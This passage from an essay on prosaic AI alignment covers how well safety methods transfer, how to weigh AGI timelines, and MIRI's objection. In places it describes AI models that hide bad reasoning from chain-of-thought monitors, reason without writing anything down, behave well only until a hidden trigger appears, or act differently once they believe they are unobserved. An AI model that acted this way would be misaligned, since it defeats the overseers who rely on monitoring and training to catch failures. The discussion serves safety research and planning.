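A monitor based on these tools would have the same requirements. Shah and colleagues mention a model's internal activity as one possible input for detecting misuse. If developers switched to a different architecture, they would have to record this activity again and retrain the monitor, but they could keep the labelled examples and the procedure. None of this work would carry over to a system without a network, though nobody would need the tools if that system were as easy to read as the hospital program.

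### Safety training when the model can act

Many developers teach chat models to decline harmful requests. An agent built on the same model has the same weights, so refusal seems like the easiest behavior to carry over. Instruction-following did generalize beyond the tasks that made up most of its training. InstructGPT answered questions about code although code was a tiny part of its training data. This excited Ouyang and colleagues because nobody could supervise a model on every task it will perform.

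But they didn't measure it systematically, and it has a downside. They had not yet trained the model to refuse, and in most cases it followed instructions that could do harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. If models learn to follow instructions in new settings more readily than they learn to refuse them, a model with more tools could become less safe without any change in its training.

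Wang and colleagues included refusals in their test of judges, so they had to define a good refusal by an agent acting over many turns. They based the verdict on the worst unsafe episode. An agent that takes several steps towards something harmful and then declines has failed, even though its last message may be identical to that of an agent that declined at once. They also included conversations that begin with ordinary technical requests and turn harmful later, when the agent is already mid-task. Training on single questions and answers gives a model no examples of such conversations.

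Among the worse records in this part of the test, the most common fault was going along with the harmful request. The researchers had picked those records to illustrate failures, so this doesn't show how often agents fail. In the human checks, two people independently chose the better record in 51 pairs about refusals, and their agreement was 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For 80 pairs about complex planning, it was 0.71. People may therefore be able to give consistent feedback on what an agent should refuse even where they disagree about how well it works.

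Shah and colleagues supplement safety training with a second line of defence, which treats the AI system as an insider who may be untrustworthy and restricts what it can access. They also suggest that reasoning models could serve as monitors, since they are slower and more careful than a cheap filter but less expensive than a person.

### When the reasoning can be read

Reading a model's chain of thought is the clearest example of a method that may not transfer. It is attractive because a model sometimes writes down what it intends to do before doing it. A monitor could then stop an action that looks harmless by itself, such as copying a file, if the text reveals a harmful purpose.

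This works partly because of how the transformer is built. Each word passes through a fixed number of layers, say a hundred, and results from earlier words can only feed into later layers. A long chain of dependent steps therefore can't fit inside the network. To continue, the model has to write a word, which re-enters at the bottom layer and gives it another hundred layers, so the text is part of the calculation when a problem is long enough.

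Designers can remove this limit on unwritten reasoning, for example by feeding the numbers at the top of the network straight back in at the bottom without turning them into a word. The model could then reason for any number of steps without writing anything. It would still pass Christiano's black-box test, so a method can fail to transfer even if AGI is prosaic.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning could also fail without a change of architecture. Models can already do short calculations within their layers without writing them down. The text could also drift into a shorthand that people can't follow, since a reward for correct answers does nothing to keep it readable. Developers could also undermine the monitoring by training the model to satisfy the monitor. Shah and colleagues warn against this for monitors in general, because the system may learn to hide bad behaviour rather than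 give it up.

An expert system's list of rules, like a language model's written reasoning, was a readable account of how the program reached its answer. The rules were a better account because the program had no other way of reaching its answer, while a language model's text may leave out something important. The field lost this readable account when it moved to neural networks, and regained part of it when language models began to reason in words. An alignment researcher from the 1960s who had studied how doctors catch errors in a list of rules might have had something useful to contribute sixty years later, after decades in which the work looked pointless.

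It still makes sense to monitor written reasoning now, because the method requires few resources and AGI, if it arrives soon, may well arrive while models still reason in text. But it would be unwise to count research on this method as preparation for every kind of AGI, or to let a safety plan depend on it without a second safeguard that works when the text is missing.

### Do general findings prescribe less?

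In most of these cases, the more widely a finding applies, the less it helps an engineer decide what to do. "Systems exploit the flaws in their judges" holds almost everywhere but doesn't suggest a specific step. "Limit the critic to 150 words" is specific, but it may hold for only one pair of models. Similarly, the method for building a probe remains usable after a particular probe stops working, and the idea of learning from comparisons outlasted every algorithm that the 2017 researchers used.

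Whether a method carries over depends more on what it needs from the system than on how specific it is. Access control is specific, since it tells engineers to give the agent no password it doesn't need. Yet it works on any machine that acts through a computer, whatever goes on inside, because it needs only a boundary that the system can't cross. Reading a chain of thought is no more specific, but it could stop working after one design change because it needs a model that has to think in words and does so honestly enough. Probes need internal numbers, and preference learning needs a system that improves against a score and a judge who can tell good from bad.

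A researcher can estimate whether a project's findings will carry over by listing what they require and asking how likely a future system is to meet those requirements. Narrow work may be the better choice even when it is less likely to carry over. Suppose a general finding has a 90 per cent chance of applying and would save two weeks, while a specific technique has a 20 per cent chance and would save six months. The technique's expected saving is about five weeks, and the finding's is less than two.

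Christiano was right that a lot of prosaic work would still be useful if AI were built by a different method, but *t* varies from one piece of work to another. It may be close to one for a catalogue of the ways judges fail. It is close to zero for a probe trained on last year's model, and would be even if AGI turned out to be a transformer.

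## Why work may count for more if AGI comes early

Christiano thought that an hour of alignment research does the most good if AGI comes early, and that early AGI is more likely to be prosaic than later AGI. If he is right, prosaic AI deserves more attention than its probability alone would suggest.

**Leverage** is how much good an hour of work does if a given scenario happens. A scenario's priority depends on its probability times its leverage. Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by some date, and her work would do five times as much good if it did. The early scenario scores 0.2 × 5 = 1 and the later ones score 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Her next hour is better spent preparing for early AGI, even though she thinks it's unlikely.

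In the 2016 essay, Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if AGI arrived within 15 years (by 2031) as if it arrived later. He called this a simple heuristic based on diminishing returns and didn't show a calculation.

### Where a factor of ten could come from

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, had already put this kind of heuristic into mathematical form at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He started from the fact that nobody knows how hard it is to make AI safe. The problem might take a hundred researcher-years or a million. If the answer is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range (100 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000 and so on), then every tenfold increase in work adds the same amount to the chance of success. In other words, the chance grows with the logarithm of the total work *N*:

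chance of success = *a* + *b* × log *N*

The value of one more unit of work is the slope of this curve, which is proportional to 1/*N*.

Suppose the field completes 5,000 researcher-years of alignment work before an early AGI, or 50,000 before a late one. An extra researcher-year adds 1/5,000 to the total in the first case and 1/50,000 in the second, which gives Christiano's factor of ten. If the work needed is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold ranges from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, completing each range adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. An extra researcher-year then raises that chance by about one in 46,000 if AGI is early and one in 460,000 if it is late.

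If AGI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on alignment, so each contribution will make up a larger share of what they achieve. The gain doesn't come from today's researchers getting to solve the easy problems, because, as a reader of Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project pointed out, whoever solves an easy problem leaves a harder one for the next person.

The factor depends heavily on the assumption that progress grows with the logarithm of total work, as Cotton-Barratt warned. If progress grew with the square root instead, the same two totals would give a factor of only about 3.2.

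He also included how likely each scenario was and how well researchers could aim at it. He defined "soon" as within 20 years and "later" as the 50 years after that, and asked a handful of colleagues for estimates. Their median answers were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that work on the soon scenario would be 1.5 times as well aimed, and that the later problem would receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these gives

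0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

so work on the less likely scenario came out about three times as valuable. But answers about resources ranged from 1.4 to 30. Putting in the lowest would reduce the result to about 0.5, and the highest would raise it to about 10.

### The effect on prosaic AI

A new approach to AI takes time to discover, develop and scale up, so if AGI arrives within a few years, its developers will probably build it with methods they already have. Leverage therefore matters when choosing which kind of AGI to plan for, as well as which arrival date.

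Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance of early AGI. Suppose also that AGI is 80 per cent likely to be prosaic if it comes early and 30 per cent likely if it comes late. These numbers are only illustrative. The overall probability of prosaic AGI is

0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 42.5 per cent

If an hour of work counts ten times as much when AGI is early, the early scenarios have a weight of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 and the late ones still have 0.75. Prosaic AGI then accounts for 2.5 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 2.225 out of 3.25, or about 68 per cent of the total weight, even though it is less likely than not.

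Changing only the leverage gives the following results:

| Value of an hour if AGI is early, compared with late | Prosaic AI's share of importance |
|---|---|
| One-third as much | 35% |
| The same | 42.5% |
| 3 times | 55% |
| 10 times | 68% |
| 30 times | 75% |

Prosaic AI's share can't rise above 80 per cent, the probability that an early AGI is prosaic, however large the leverage. If prosaic AGI were equally likely at every date, leverage would make no difference to the share. Someone impressed by the recent progress of known methods might put the probability that AGI is prosaic at 95 per cent if it comes early and 60 per cent if it comes late. A tenfold leverage would then raise prosaic AI's share from 69 to 87 per cent. Leverage would matter less than in the original example, because prosaic AI would already have most of the share on probability alone.

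### What could shrink the factor

Cotton-Barratt's first calculation assumed that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. He then tried the opposite extreme, in which existing work attracts new work and the total grows exponentially. Someone who adds 1 per cent to the total today then makes it 1 per cent larger at every later date. With logarithmic returns, that raises the chance of success by the same amount whether AGI arrives in 10 years or 50, so the factor of ten disappears.

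The remaining difference comes from past work, since a contribution makes up a larger percentage of a smaller total. His colleagues' median guess was that three times as much work had been done on the later problem as on the soon one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on early AI came out about two-thirds as valuable as work on later AI. He thought the truth lay between his two models. A researcher who writes papers alone is closer to the first, and one who trains ten others is closer to the second.

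Past work also weakens the first model's conclusion when it helps in both scenarios. Suppose researchers have done 10,000 researcher-years of relevant work, and will add 5,000 before an early AGI or 50,000 before a late one. The totals become 15,000 and 60,000, so the factor falls from ten to four. Christiano made his guess when the field had hardly any past work, so his guess may be too high for someone starting in 2026.

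AI systems may do much of the later research themselves, a possibility Shah and colleagues plan for. If they did 45,000 researcher-years of reliable alignment research in the months before an early AGI, the total amount of research would be the same as if AGI came late. An extra hour of ordinary human research would then no longer count for more in the early case. Work that made the AI systems' research trustworthy could still be very valuable, because all of that research would depend on it.

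### What a success is worth

Preventing a disaster does more good if the surviving world goes on to do well. In Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill argue that comparisons of AI timelines usually leave this out. The note describes three dates by which AI research and development might become fully automated.

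- **The end of 2027.** One of the current leading US companies very likely develops transformative AI in a world much like today's. There are no binding international agreements on it, and people working on AI safety have plenty of money but too little time to spend most of it well.
- **The end of 2035.** The US probably still leads, though China might. Governments and companies have had a decade to get used to AI at today's level, and progress may have stalled for a while when the current paradigm reached its limits.
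- **The end of 2045.** The US and China are about equally likely to lead, AI is deeply integrated into the economy, and progress after automation is probably slower than in the earlier scenarios.

If AGI comes later, people have more time to build up resources. The effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At those rates, its resources would be about two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. People would also understand more after eight to eighteen more years of science, philosophy and work on strategy. MacAskill and Taylor point out that researchers have publicly analysed some plausible dangers, such as AI-assisted coups, in depth only in the last few years.

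But other people gain time too, and by 2035 governments and philanthropists may be spending heavily on the same risks, which would leave fewer good opportunities. The same argument from diminishing returns supports the tenfold estimate. If returns are logarithmic and these resources stand in for the whole field, growth of two to six times would make an hour of work that many times as valuable in the 2027 scenario.

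MacAskill and Taylor then estimate, for each date, how good the future would be if AI did not take over. They assume that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible one, and that humanity has to pass several tests to reach such a future. They multiply the chances of passing these tests to get a score for each date. Each chance in the table is conditional on AI not taking over and on humanity having passed the tests in the rows above.

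| Taylor's estimate / MacAskill's estimate | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| No failure to reflect well or to bargain between values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
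| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

The note also lists a fifth factor, the chance of reaching a near-best future after passing all these tests. MacAskill and Taylor had no strong opinion on how it varied with the date, so they set it to one throughout.

Taylor's first row shows how one danger can grow as another shrinks. She and MacAskill define extreme concentration of power as fewer than 20 people controlling almost all the world's resources. For 2027 she gives China a 10 per cent chance of a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and a 50 per cent chance that such a lead would end in extreme concentration of power. She gives the US an 85 per cent chance of such a lead, with a 22 per cent risk of a coup if it has one. Together these give about a 24 per cent chance of extreme concentration of power, and so a 76 per cent chance of avoiding it. For 2035 she lowers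 the US coup risk to 10 per cent, because institutions will have had more time to prepare, but raises China's chance of dominance to 30 per cent.

By Taylor's estimates, the future is worth 29 per cent more after medium timelines than after short ones, and by MacAskill's, 54 per cent more. Forethought rounds this to 30 to 50 per cent. Its comparison with long timelines contains a small error. The note gives products of 0.14 and 0.043 for 2045, but its probabilities multiply to about 0.16 and 0.042. With the corrected products, medium timelines are about 60 to 75 per cent better than long ones, not 55 to 90 per cent as the note reports, and they still have the highest score.

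The two authors' estimates of how likely a near-best future is differ almost fivefold, mainly because MacAskill is much more pessimistic about people's values. This hardly affects their advice, which depends only on the ratio between dates. But they call many of the inputs guesses that they can't fully explain, and say they might have ranked short timelines highest on another day. Before the exercise, they had expected longer timelines to rank highest. They consider the numbers less important than the point that the value of a success can vary with its date.

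### Different answers for different people

Leaving aside how likely each date is, MacAskill and Taylor's estimate implies that someone who could reduce the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should prefer to prepare for 2027 only if she could reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that scenario. This threshold would matter little if early work had a tenfold advantage, but it could decide the matter if the advantage were twofold or less.

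Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once meet the threshold. There are few of them, and many work at or with the companies now in the lead, so developers are more likely to adopt their methods. If a government project or a company in China takes the lead later, these researchers and policymakers will probably have less influence.

Funders would probably find it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, because new organisations take time to set up and new researchers take time to train. If progress is slower, funders may also have a long period in which they can pay for human-level AI researchers, whose numbers they could increase much faster than a human workforce.

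People who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover have the most reason to focus on scenarios where AGI comes late. Their work helps only if humanity keeps control, and MacAskill and Taylor think this is more likely when there is more time to prepare. They are unsure whether the work would achieve more or less at a later date. Overall, they think efforts to prevent takeover have the most leverage if AGI is 2 to 10 years away, with direct work nearer 2 years and funding nearer 10. For improving the future in other ways, they suggest focusing on scenarios where AGI is more than 10 years away.

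Most alignment research is direct work against takeover, so this supports Christiano's conclusion for researchers who are already trained. The note also gives a reason for caution specific to prosaic AI. Current models learn a great deal about human values from text, so the current paradigm may be unusually safe. An early AGI would probably come from that paradigm, and if it were easy to align, researchers would have less risk to remove and so less leverage.

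### How dangerous the early scenarios are

In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney explains how the overall danger of AI affects which AGI date to plan for. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely may expect most of the danger to come from unusually early AGI. For example, suppose early AGI has a 25 per cent chance, and the risk of catastrophe is 40 per cent if it happens and 5 per cent otherwise. Early AGI then contributes 10 percentage points of risk and later AGI 3.75, so 73 per cent of the danger comes from early AGI.

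Someone who considers a catastrophe very likely may reach the opposite conclusion. If early AGI would almost certainly end badly whatever researchers did, they should prepare for the scenarios in which they still have a reasonable chance. Delaney compares this to a logistic curve, which is nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat at the top. An extra hour achieves little at the bottom because too much remains undone. If aligning AGI required at least 20,000 researcher-years, for example, adding one more to a total of 5,000 would achieve nothing. In the logarithmic model, by contrast, an extra hour is always worth more when the total is small.

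Delaney thinks the reasons for acting on shorter timelines are slightly stronger. As a rough guide, he suggests focusing on the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AGI will have arrived. Like MacAskill and Taylor, he would vary this by person. He thinks staff at leading AI companies should focus on very short timelines and secondary-school students on longer ones, even if they agree on the probabilities.

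### An estimate by period

The essay "Timelines to what?", published online in Multiplier, applies the idea of leverage to a forecast of when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI's effect on the world. These decisions won't all come in the year AGI arrives. People have probably already made some of them, and if humanity avoids the worst risks, they will still have to decide how to use what AI can do.

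The forecast comes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He puts the chance of full automation of AI research at about 25 per cent by September 2028 and 50 per cent by March 2031, but expects much of the important decision-making to come later. The essay then multiplies his shares by its own estimates of leverage.

| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Product | Share after weighting |
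|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2036 | 45% | 1 | 45 | 44% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

Each final share is its product divided by 103.3, the sum of the products. The weighting moves the period before 2029 from by far the least important to tied for most important. This is enough to change career advice. In the essay's example, a two-year master's degree that would make someone 40 per cent more effective is worthwhile under Greenblatt's original shares but not under the weighted ones, because the student would miss 2027 and 2028.

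The multipliers have a weak basis. They come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and the essay says they may be totally wrong. With multipliers of 2, 1 and 1/2 instead, the shares become about 32, 47 and 21 per cent, which puts the middle period clearly ahead. The ninefold gap between the first and last periods also isn't independent support for Christiano's factor of ten, because both depend largely on the view that fewer people will have worked on the problem if AGI arrives early.

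The forecast also covers every kind of important decision about AI, including how people use it once they know it is safe. Alignment researchers have to finish much of their work before developers deploy a system that could take over, so a forecast made for them would probably give more weight to earlier years.

Multiplier also argues that a researcher preparing for short timelines probably already knows the main companies and techniques involved. One preparing for long timelines has to guess at a situation that may be quite different, and many others will have time to work on the same problem. The degree at least keeps its value if AGI comes later than expected, whereas a wrong guess about the technology may make the research useless.

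### Will preparations for early AGI still help later?

Greenblatt expects most work aimed at short timelines to transfer well to longer ones, but thinks work aimed at long timelines transfers less well to shorter ones in practice. If that is right, preparing for early AGI is less risky than it looks, because the work loses only part of its value if AGI comes later.

Suppose AGI has a 25 per cent chance of coming early, and an hour of work is worth 10 units if it suits an early arrival and 1 unit if it suits a late one. If short-timeline work keeps half its value when AGI comes late, an hour of it is worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 2.9 units. If only a fifth of the value of long-timeline work is ready in time for an early arrival, an hour of it is worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25 units. Short-timeline work would be worth more even if both kinds transferred equally well, but the difference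 in transfer widens the gap.

There are good reasons to expect work to count for somewhat more if AGI comes early. People who have more time than they expected can make a new plan, as Delaney points out, but nobody can get ten years back once AGI has arrived. Research aimed at short timelines also builds a community that can later work on other problems.

However, Delaney notes that some work, such as building a community, has to happen in sequence and can't be rushed at the end. If everyone waits for evidence of long timelines before starting it, they lose useful years. The asymmetry is also weaker for some kinds of prosaic research than for others. The method for learning from human preferences still worked when researchers moved from simulated robots to language models, but a single change of architecture could make a way of monitoring written reasoning useless, and a late AGI leaves more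 time for that change to happen. None of these writers measured how well short-timeline work had transferred in the past, so the claim is a judgement based on experience.

### Too early for research to matter

Leverage can't keep rising as AGI gets closer. If AGI arrives next month, a researcher who starts a new project today won't have results in time for developers to use them. The formula 1/*N* doesn't account for this because it treats an hour of work as useful no matter when someone does it. Experiments take time, and researchers often have to finish one before they can design the next.

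This matters more in 2026 than it did when Christiano wrote. His early scenarios stretched 15 years ahead, long enough to train researchers and take an idea through several rounds of experiments. Debate, for instance, was proposed in 2018, and it took eight years to get evidence that training with it reduces reward hacking. As of October 2026, little more than two years remain in the period that "Timelines to what?" weights most heavily per year. An estimate of leverage that justified starting a research field in 2016 doesn't automatically justify starting a five-year project now, even on prosaic AI.

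In the earliest scenarios, the valuable work is mostly on existing methods. According to Forethought, what matters most under short timelines includes detailed plans for using these methods. A plan for AGI by 2028 can't depend on a breakthrough in alignment theory. It has to specify which monitors a company should run first, who may access the model's weights, and what evidence would justify letting an AI system do safety research.

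Some measures under such a plan may need little new research. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord argued for banning work that makes a model's reasoning impossible to monitor. He thought developers already seemed reluctant to give up readable reasoning, and that agreements between companies could strengthen that reluctance. A ban would preserve readable reasoning as a safeguard for an early AGI, even if the wider alignment problem were still unsolved.

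### Planning without knowing the date

Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach relies on safeguards that developers can add at short notice. It aims to prepare for early AGI without relying on a prediction of when it will arrive. If AGI comes later, developers can use the extra time to improve the safeguards. A research programme that produces nothing usable until it is complete may not be ready in time, however good its final result might be.

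Shah and colleagues' approach assumes that a modest increase in computation or research effort won't cause a large jump in capability, which would let developers test their safeguards on each new system and fix what fails. It doesn't assume that these improvements will come slowly. If automated research produced five of them in a year, developers would have five chances to discover a problem, but only a couple of months to deal with each. The plan may therefore need AI to do more of the safety work, and DeepMind's researchers say they could adapt it to building an AI system that does safety research.

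The decision to plan only for the next several increases in scale fits the argument about leverage well, because researchers can best target nearby systems and have the least time to prepare for them. It also means someone else has to start any ten-year effort to develop protections against more powerful systems.

Ord thinks the AI safety community may be neglecting such long projects, though he also thinks governments pay far too little attention to early AGI. He recommends "broad timelines", or planning for the whole range of credible dates. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from about three years to more than a hundred. He compares this to a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or in ten. The town needs an evacuation plan now, but it should also begin the earthworks that would divert the lava if the eruption comes later. Different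 people can do each job, so nobody has to divide their time between all the possible dates.

In the same interview, Ord accepted that work aimed at short timelines has special advantages, because it is more concrete, more neglected, and prepares for the time when society is least ready. But he argued that a five-year project might lose only 20 to 50 per cent of its expected value because AI could arrive first, and could easily make up for this if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of a shorter one. His examples of work that may need years included the search for alternatives to current alignment methods.

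Leverage increases the loss. If there is a 20 per cent chance that AGI arrives before the project is finished, and work counts ten times as much in that case, the project misses 2 out of 2.8 units of importance, or 71 per cent. To match a short project that is useful in every scenario, it would have to be 3.5 times as valuable. If the chance is 50 per cent, it would have to be 11 times as valuable. With a leverage of three, the figures fall to 1.75 and 4 times. A long project of the kind Ord has in mind could be valuable enough in most of these cases, but one only slightly better than the short alternative would not be in any of them.

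Fear of looking foolish can wrongly deter people from both long projects and preparing for early AGI. Ord warned against avoiding a long project merely because one would feel like a "chump" if AGI made it obsolete. Cotton-Barratt had seen the opposite problem in 2015, when few people expected AGI soon. If early AGI has a 1 per cent chance, people who prepare for it will seem to have wasted their careers 99 times out of 100, even if preparing was the right decision.

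## Whether prosaic AI can be aligned at all

All the estimates of leverage assume that work on prosaic AI can succeed. Researchers at MIRI doubt this, because they think developers will lose control of any superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) built with anything like today's methods, whatever alignment research comes first. If MIRI's researchers are right, it hardly matters how early that research starts or how much of it carries over.

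### MIRI's objection

A developer can go wrong by choosing a bad objective, such as profit. Researchers call the task of avoiding this mistake "outer alignment". MIRI's more distinctive worry is about inner alignment, which can fail even when the objective is perfect.

Suppose an objective scored every action by exactly how good it was for people. Gradient descent would adjust a network's weights until the network scored well in the situations it met during training. But the score depends only on what the network does, and networks with very different aims can do the same things. One network might aim for people to flourish, while another might pursue an unrelated goal and behave well because it predicts that developers would otherwise change it. Both would get the highest score in training, and their behavior would differ only when they could achieve their aims without anyone's approval.

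MIRI's main illustration is human evolution, which selected for offspring but gave people drives such as hunger, lust and curiosity. These drives led to children in the conditions of the time, but often don't in a world with contraception. Explaining this worry to 80,000 Hours, Christiano said that a network might similarly help people as a by-product of drives for something else, and could then behave very strangely in new conditions.

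MIRI also has a less theoretical reason for pessimism, which Christiano described in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview. Doing something right is usually a lot harder than just doing it, so if alignment adds even a few steps to building AI, a large and disorganised company may well get one of them wrong. On outer alignment, by contrast, Christiano thought MIRI had conceded a lot over the previous four years.

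### The 2025 version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Nate Soares, its president, presented the objection to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. Their claim is specifically about prosaic AI, and it leaves open the possibility that a different method, based on much deeper understanding, could be safe.

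The book's chapter on evolution is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave its example of food. A taste for sugar and fat once led people to eat healthily, but when they learned to manufacture food, it led them to Oreos and Doritos. The gap between what people wanted and what was good for them was small until technology gave them more options. Soares expects the helpfulness of today's AI to break down in a similar way.

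In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes and adapts when obstacles come up, whether or not it has feelings. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that a system which acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is not therefore probably 95 per cent nice, because it could have many reasons for acting nicely now that would do people no good later. Engineers can't settle the matter by reading the weights either. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* compares this to predicting a person's behaviour from their DNA, except that engineers know even less about how weights produce behaviour than is known about how DNA does.

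MIRI has changed its work to match. It says it did mainly technical research from 2000 to about 2022 (MIRI, 2025). In a 2024 strategy update, it still listed research as one of its three priorities, but expected policy and communications to rank above it. By late 2025 it described its main activity as raising the alarm, and supported only "a small amount" of its own technical alignment research. Its provisional 2026 budget was about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. The research figure included most of its governance work. In 2026 MIRI published policy memos and started a channel for AI news and analysis.

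*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al.) sets out the policy that MIRI's governance team wants. Under it, countries would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities but keep access to today's safe applications.

The alternative to prosaic alignment has changed since Christiano made his case. In 2016, someone who accepted MIRI's objection would probably have worked on a theory of rational agents, but today they would be more likely to campaign for a halt to AI development.

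### Designers can look for failures

Christiano's first reply was that evolution was not an attempt to solve the problem. Natural selection acted on people only in the surroundings they happened to live in, whereas developers can choose the situations they train models on.

One way to use this freedom is adversarial training. A person or another AI system looks for inputs that would make the trained system behave badly, and developers then train the system on those inputs. Christiano applied this to evolution. An adversary who noticed that people care about art could put them in surroundings full of opportunities to make it, and select against anyone who then had no children. He admitted that this sounds evil when the goal is reproduction, but the same procedure could select for something good.

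The weakness of adversarial training is that some failures are easy for a system to trigger but nearly impossible for anyone else to find. Suppose a system behaves well until it sees the two prime factors of a particular 600-digit number. It can recognize them by multiplying them together. But if nobody can factor the number, no adversary can construct the input that would expose the failure, so training never corrects it. A real system might wait for a more natural trigger, such as convincing evidence that it is running outside a test. Training would miss that failure too if an adversary couldn't fake the evidence well enough.

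Christiano told AI Impacts that he recognised this obstacle and saw two possible ways round it. The adversary could describe how a failure might happen without producing the input that would cause it. Alternatively, researchers could look inside the network and notice that its behaviour depends on something it shouldn't. MIRI's researchers thought that neither idea addressed the essence of the problem. Christiano answered that hardly any concrete proposals had been tried and failed yet, so he didn't see how they could know what the essence was.

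Both ideas were still research projects when he suggested them. Looking inside also has a problem common to all monitors: if developers train the network against what they find, it may learn to hide a bad goal rather than lose it.

### Breeding instead of evolution

Christiano also questioned whether natural selection was the right comparison. He asked his interviewers to imagine breeding an animal to be slightly smarter than humans, docile and friendly. He thought that might well work.

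An online post, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, develops this idea in response to the book. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and in what surroundings, much as developers choose the training text and the rewards. Dogs are the encouraging case because they have lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves and respond strongly to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Gradient descent should also be more precise than breeding, because it adjusts every weight in response to every example, while a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation.

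The post also describes the limits of its comparison with dog breeding. Dogs with superhuman intelligence might decide that they could create better owners than people, and replace us with them. Breeders also understand far more than their dogs, which can't plan to behave well until the breeder is no longer watching. Developers of superintelligence would lack this large advantage.

MIRI replied to Christiano that friendliness bred into an animal wouldn't survive a radical change in its intelligence or circumstances. Christiano didn't think it had to. People would breed something slightly smarter than themselves, which would help them breed something slightly smarter again, and so on. Similarly, each generation of AI systems would help to train and check the next. Humans might eventually stop contributing once they trusted a system to judge as they would. He acknowledged that the handover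 would be tricky, because a system that people trusted in 2042 would never have trained on anything that happened in 2043.

Whether such a chain holds depends on whether later generations can repair small errors. If each generation has an independent 99 per cent chance of passing on its alignment, and a mistake can't be undone, the chance that alignment survives 20 generations is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82 per cent. After 100 generations it is about 37 per cent. But if each generation is better than the last at finding and repairing mistakes, the chance of failure per step should fall, and the overall chance of survival could stay high. Christiano thinks this second pattern is plausible because more and more intelligence goes into maintaining alignment. MIRI's researchers seem to expect alignment to degrade gradually. Nobody can measure the error rate until there are several such generations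 to study.

The chain also needs small steps. MIRI's supporters have used evolution to argue that the steps may be large, because human abilities rose so suddenly compared with those of other animals. Quintin Pope disputes this in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argues that in most species, almost everything an animal learns dies with it, and only slight changes in inherited traits reach the next generation. On his account, human abilities rose abruptly because a breakthrough repaired this loss, and AI training has no comparable loss to repair, since a network's weights keep what it learned. His argument greatly weakens one reason to expect a jump. It doesn't exclude jumps with other causes, such as automated AI research, and it has little bearing on the claim that training may produce the wrong aims.

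### How hard it is to show that nothing works

Christiano's second reply is that it's hard to be confident that prosaic AI can't be aligned, because showing this would require ruling out every method that anyone could ever think of. In 2016 he compared saying that it can't be aligned to saying that nobody will ever find a way to break into a particular computer system. MIRI had pointed out serious difficulties but had offered nothing close to a proof.

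His experience with algorithms gave him another reason for optimism. He said in 2019 that if you write down algorithmic problems more or less at random, many turn out to be provably impossible. Of the rest, many take a year of effort, and many others take ten or a hundred. Few are possible but resist a huge amount of work, though factoring large numbers comes close to being one. He therefore saw some early failed attempts at alignment as little evidence of how hard it was. He put the chance that researchers would solve it on paper before anyone needed the solution at one in three or more. He guessed that MIRI's researchers would put it barely above zero.

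These estimates rest on a comparison that may not hold. Christiano himself said that the pattern is clearest for cleanly stated problems, and that messier ones are more likely to need a lot of work. Alignment is messy because it involves human judgement and networks whose weights nobody can interpret. Even if a solution is possible, MIRI's warning still holds if developers build superintelligence before anyone finds it.

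Developers also face the difficulty of proving universal claims, because to show that a system is safe, they would have to rule out every situation in which it might do something disastrous. The same kind of doubt that makes MIRI's certainty look excessive should therefore make a company cautious about declaring its system safe.

Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book tend to attack its certainty more than its concern. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, agrees with about half of what they say but argues that they prove much less than they claim. It identifies two unstated premises that matter as much as the three they argue for at length.

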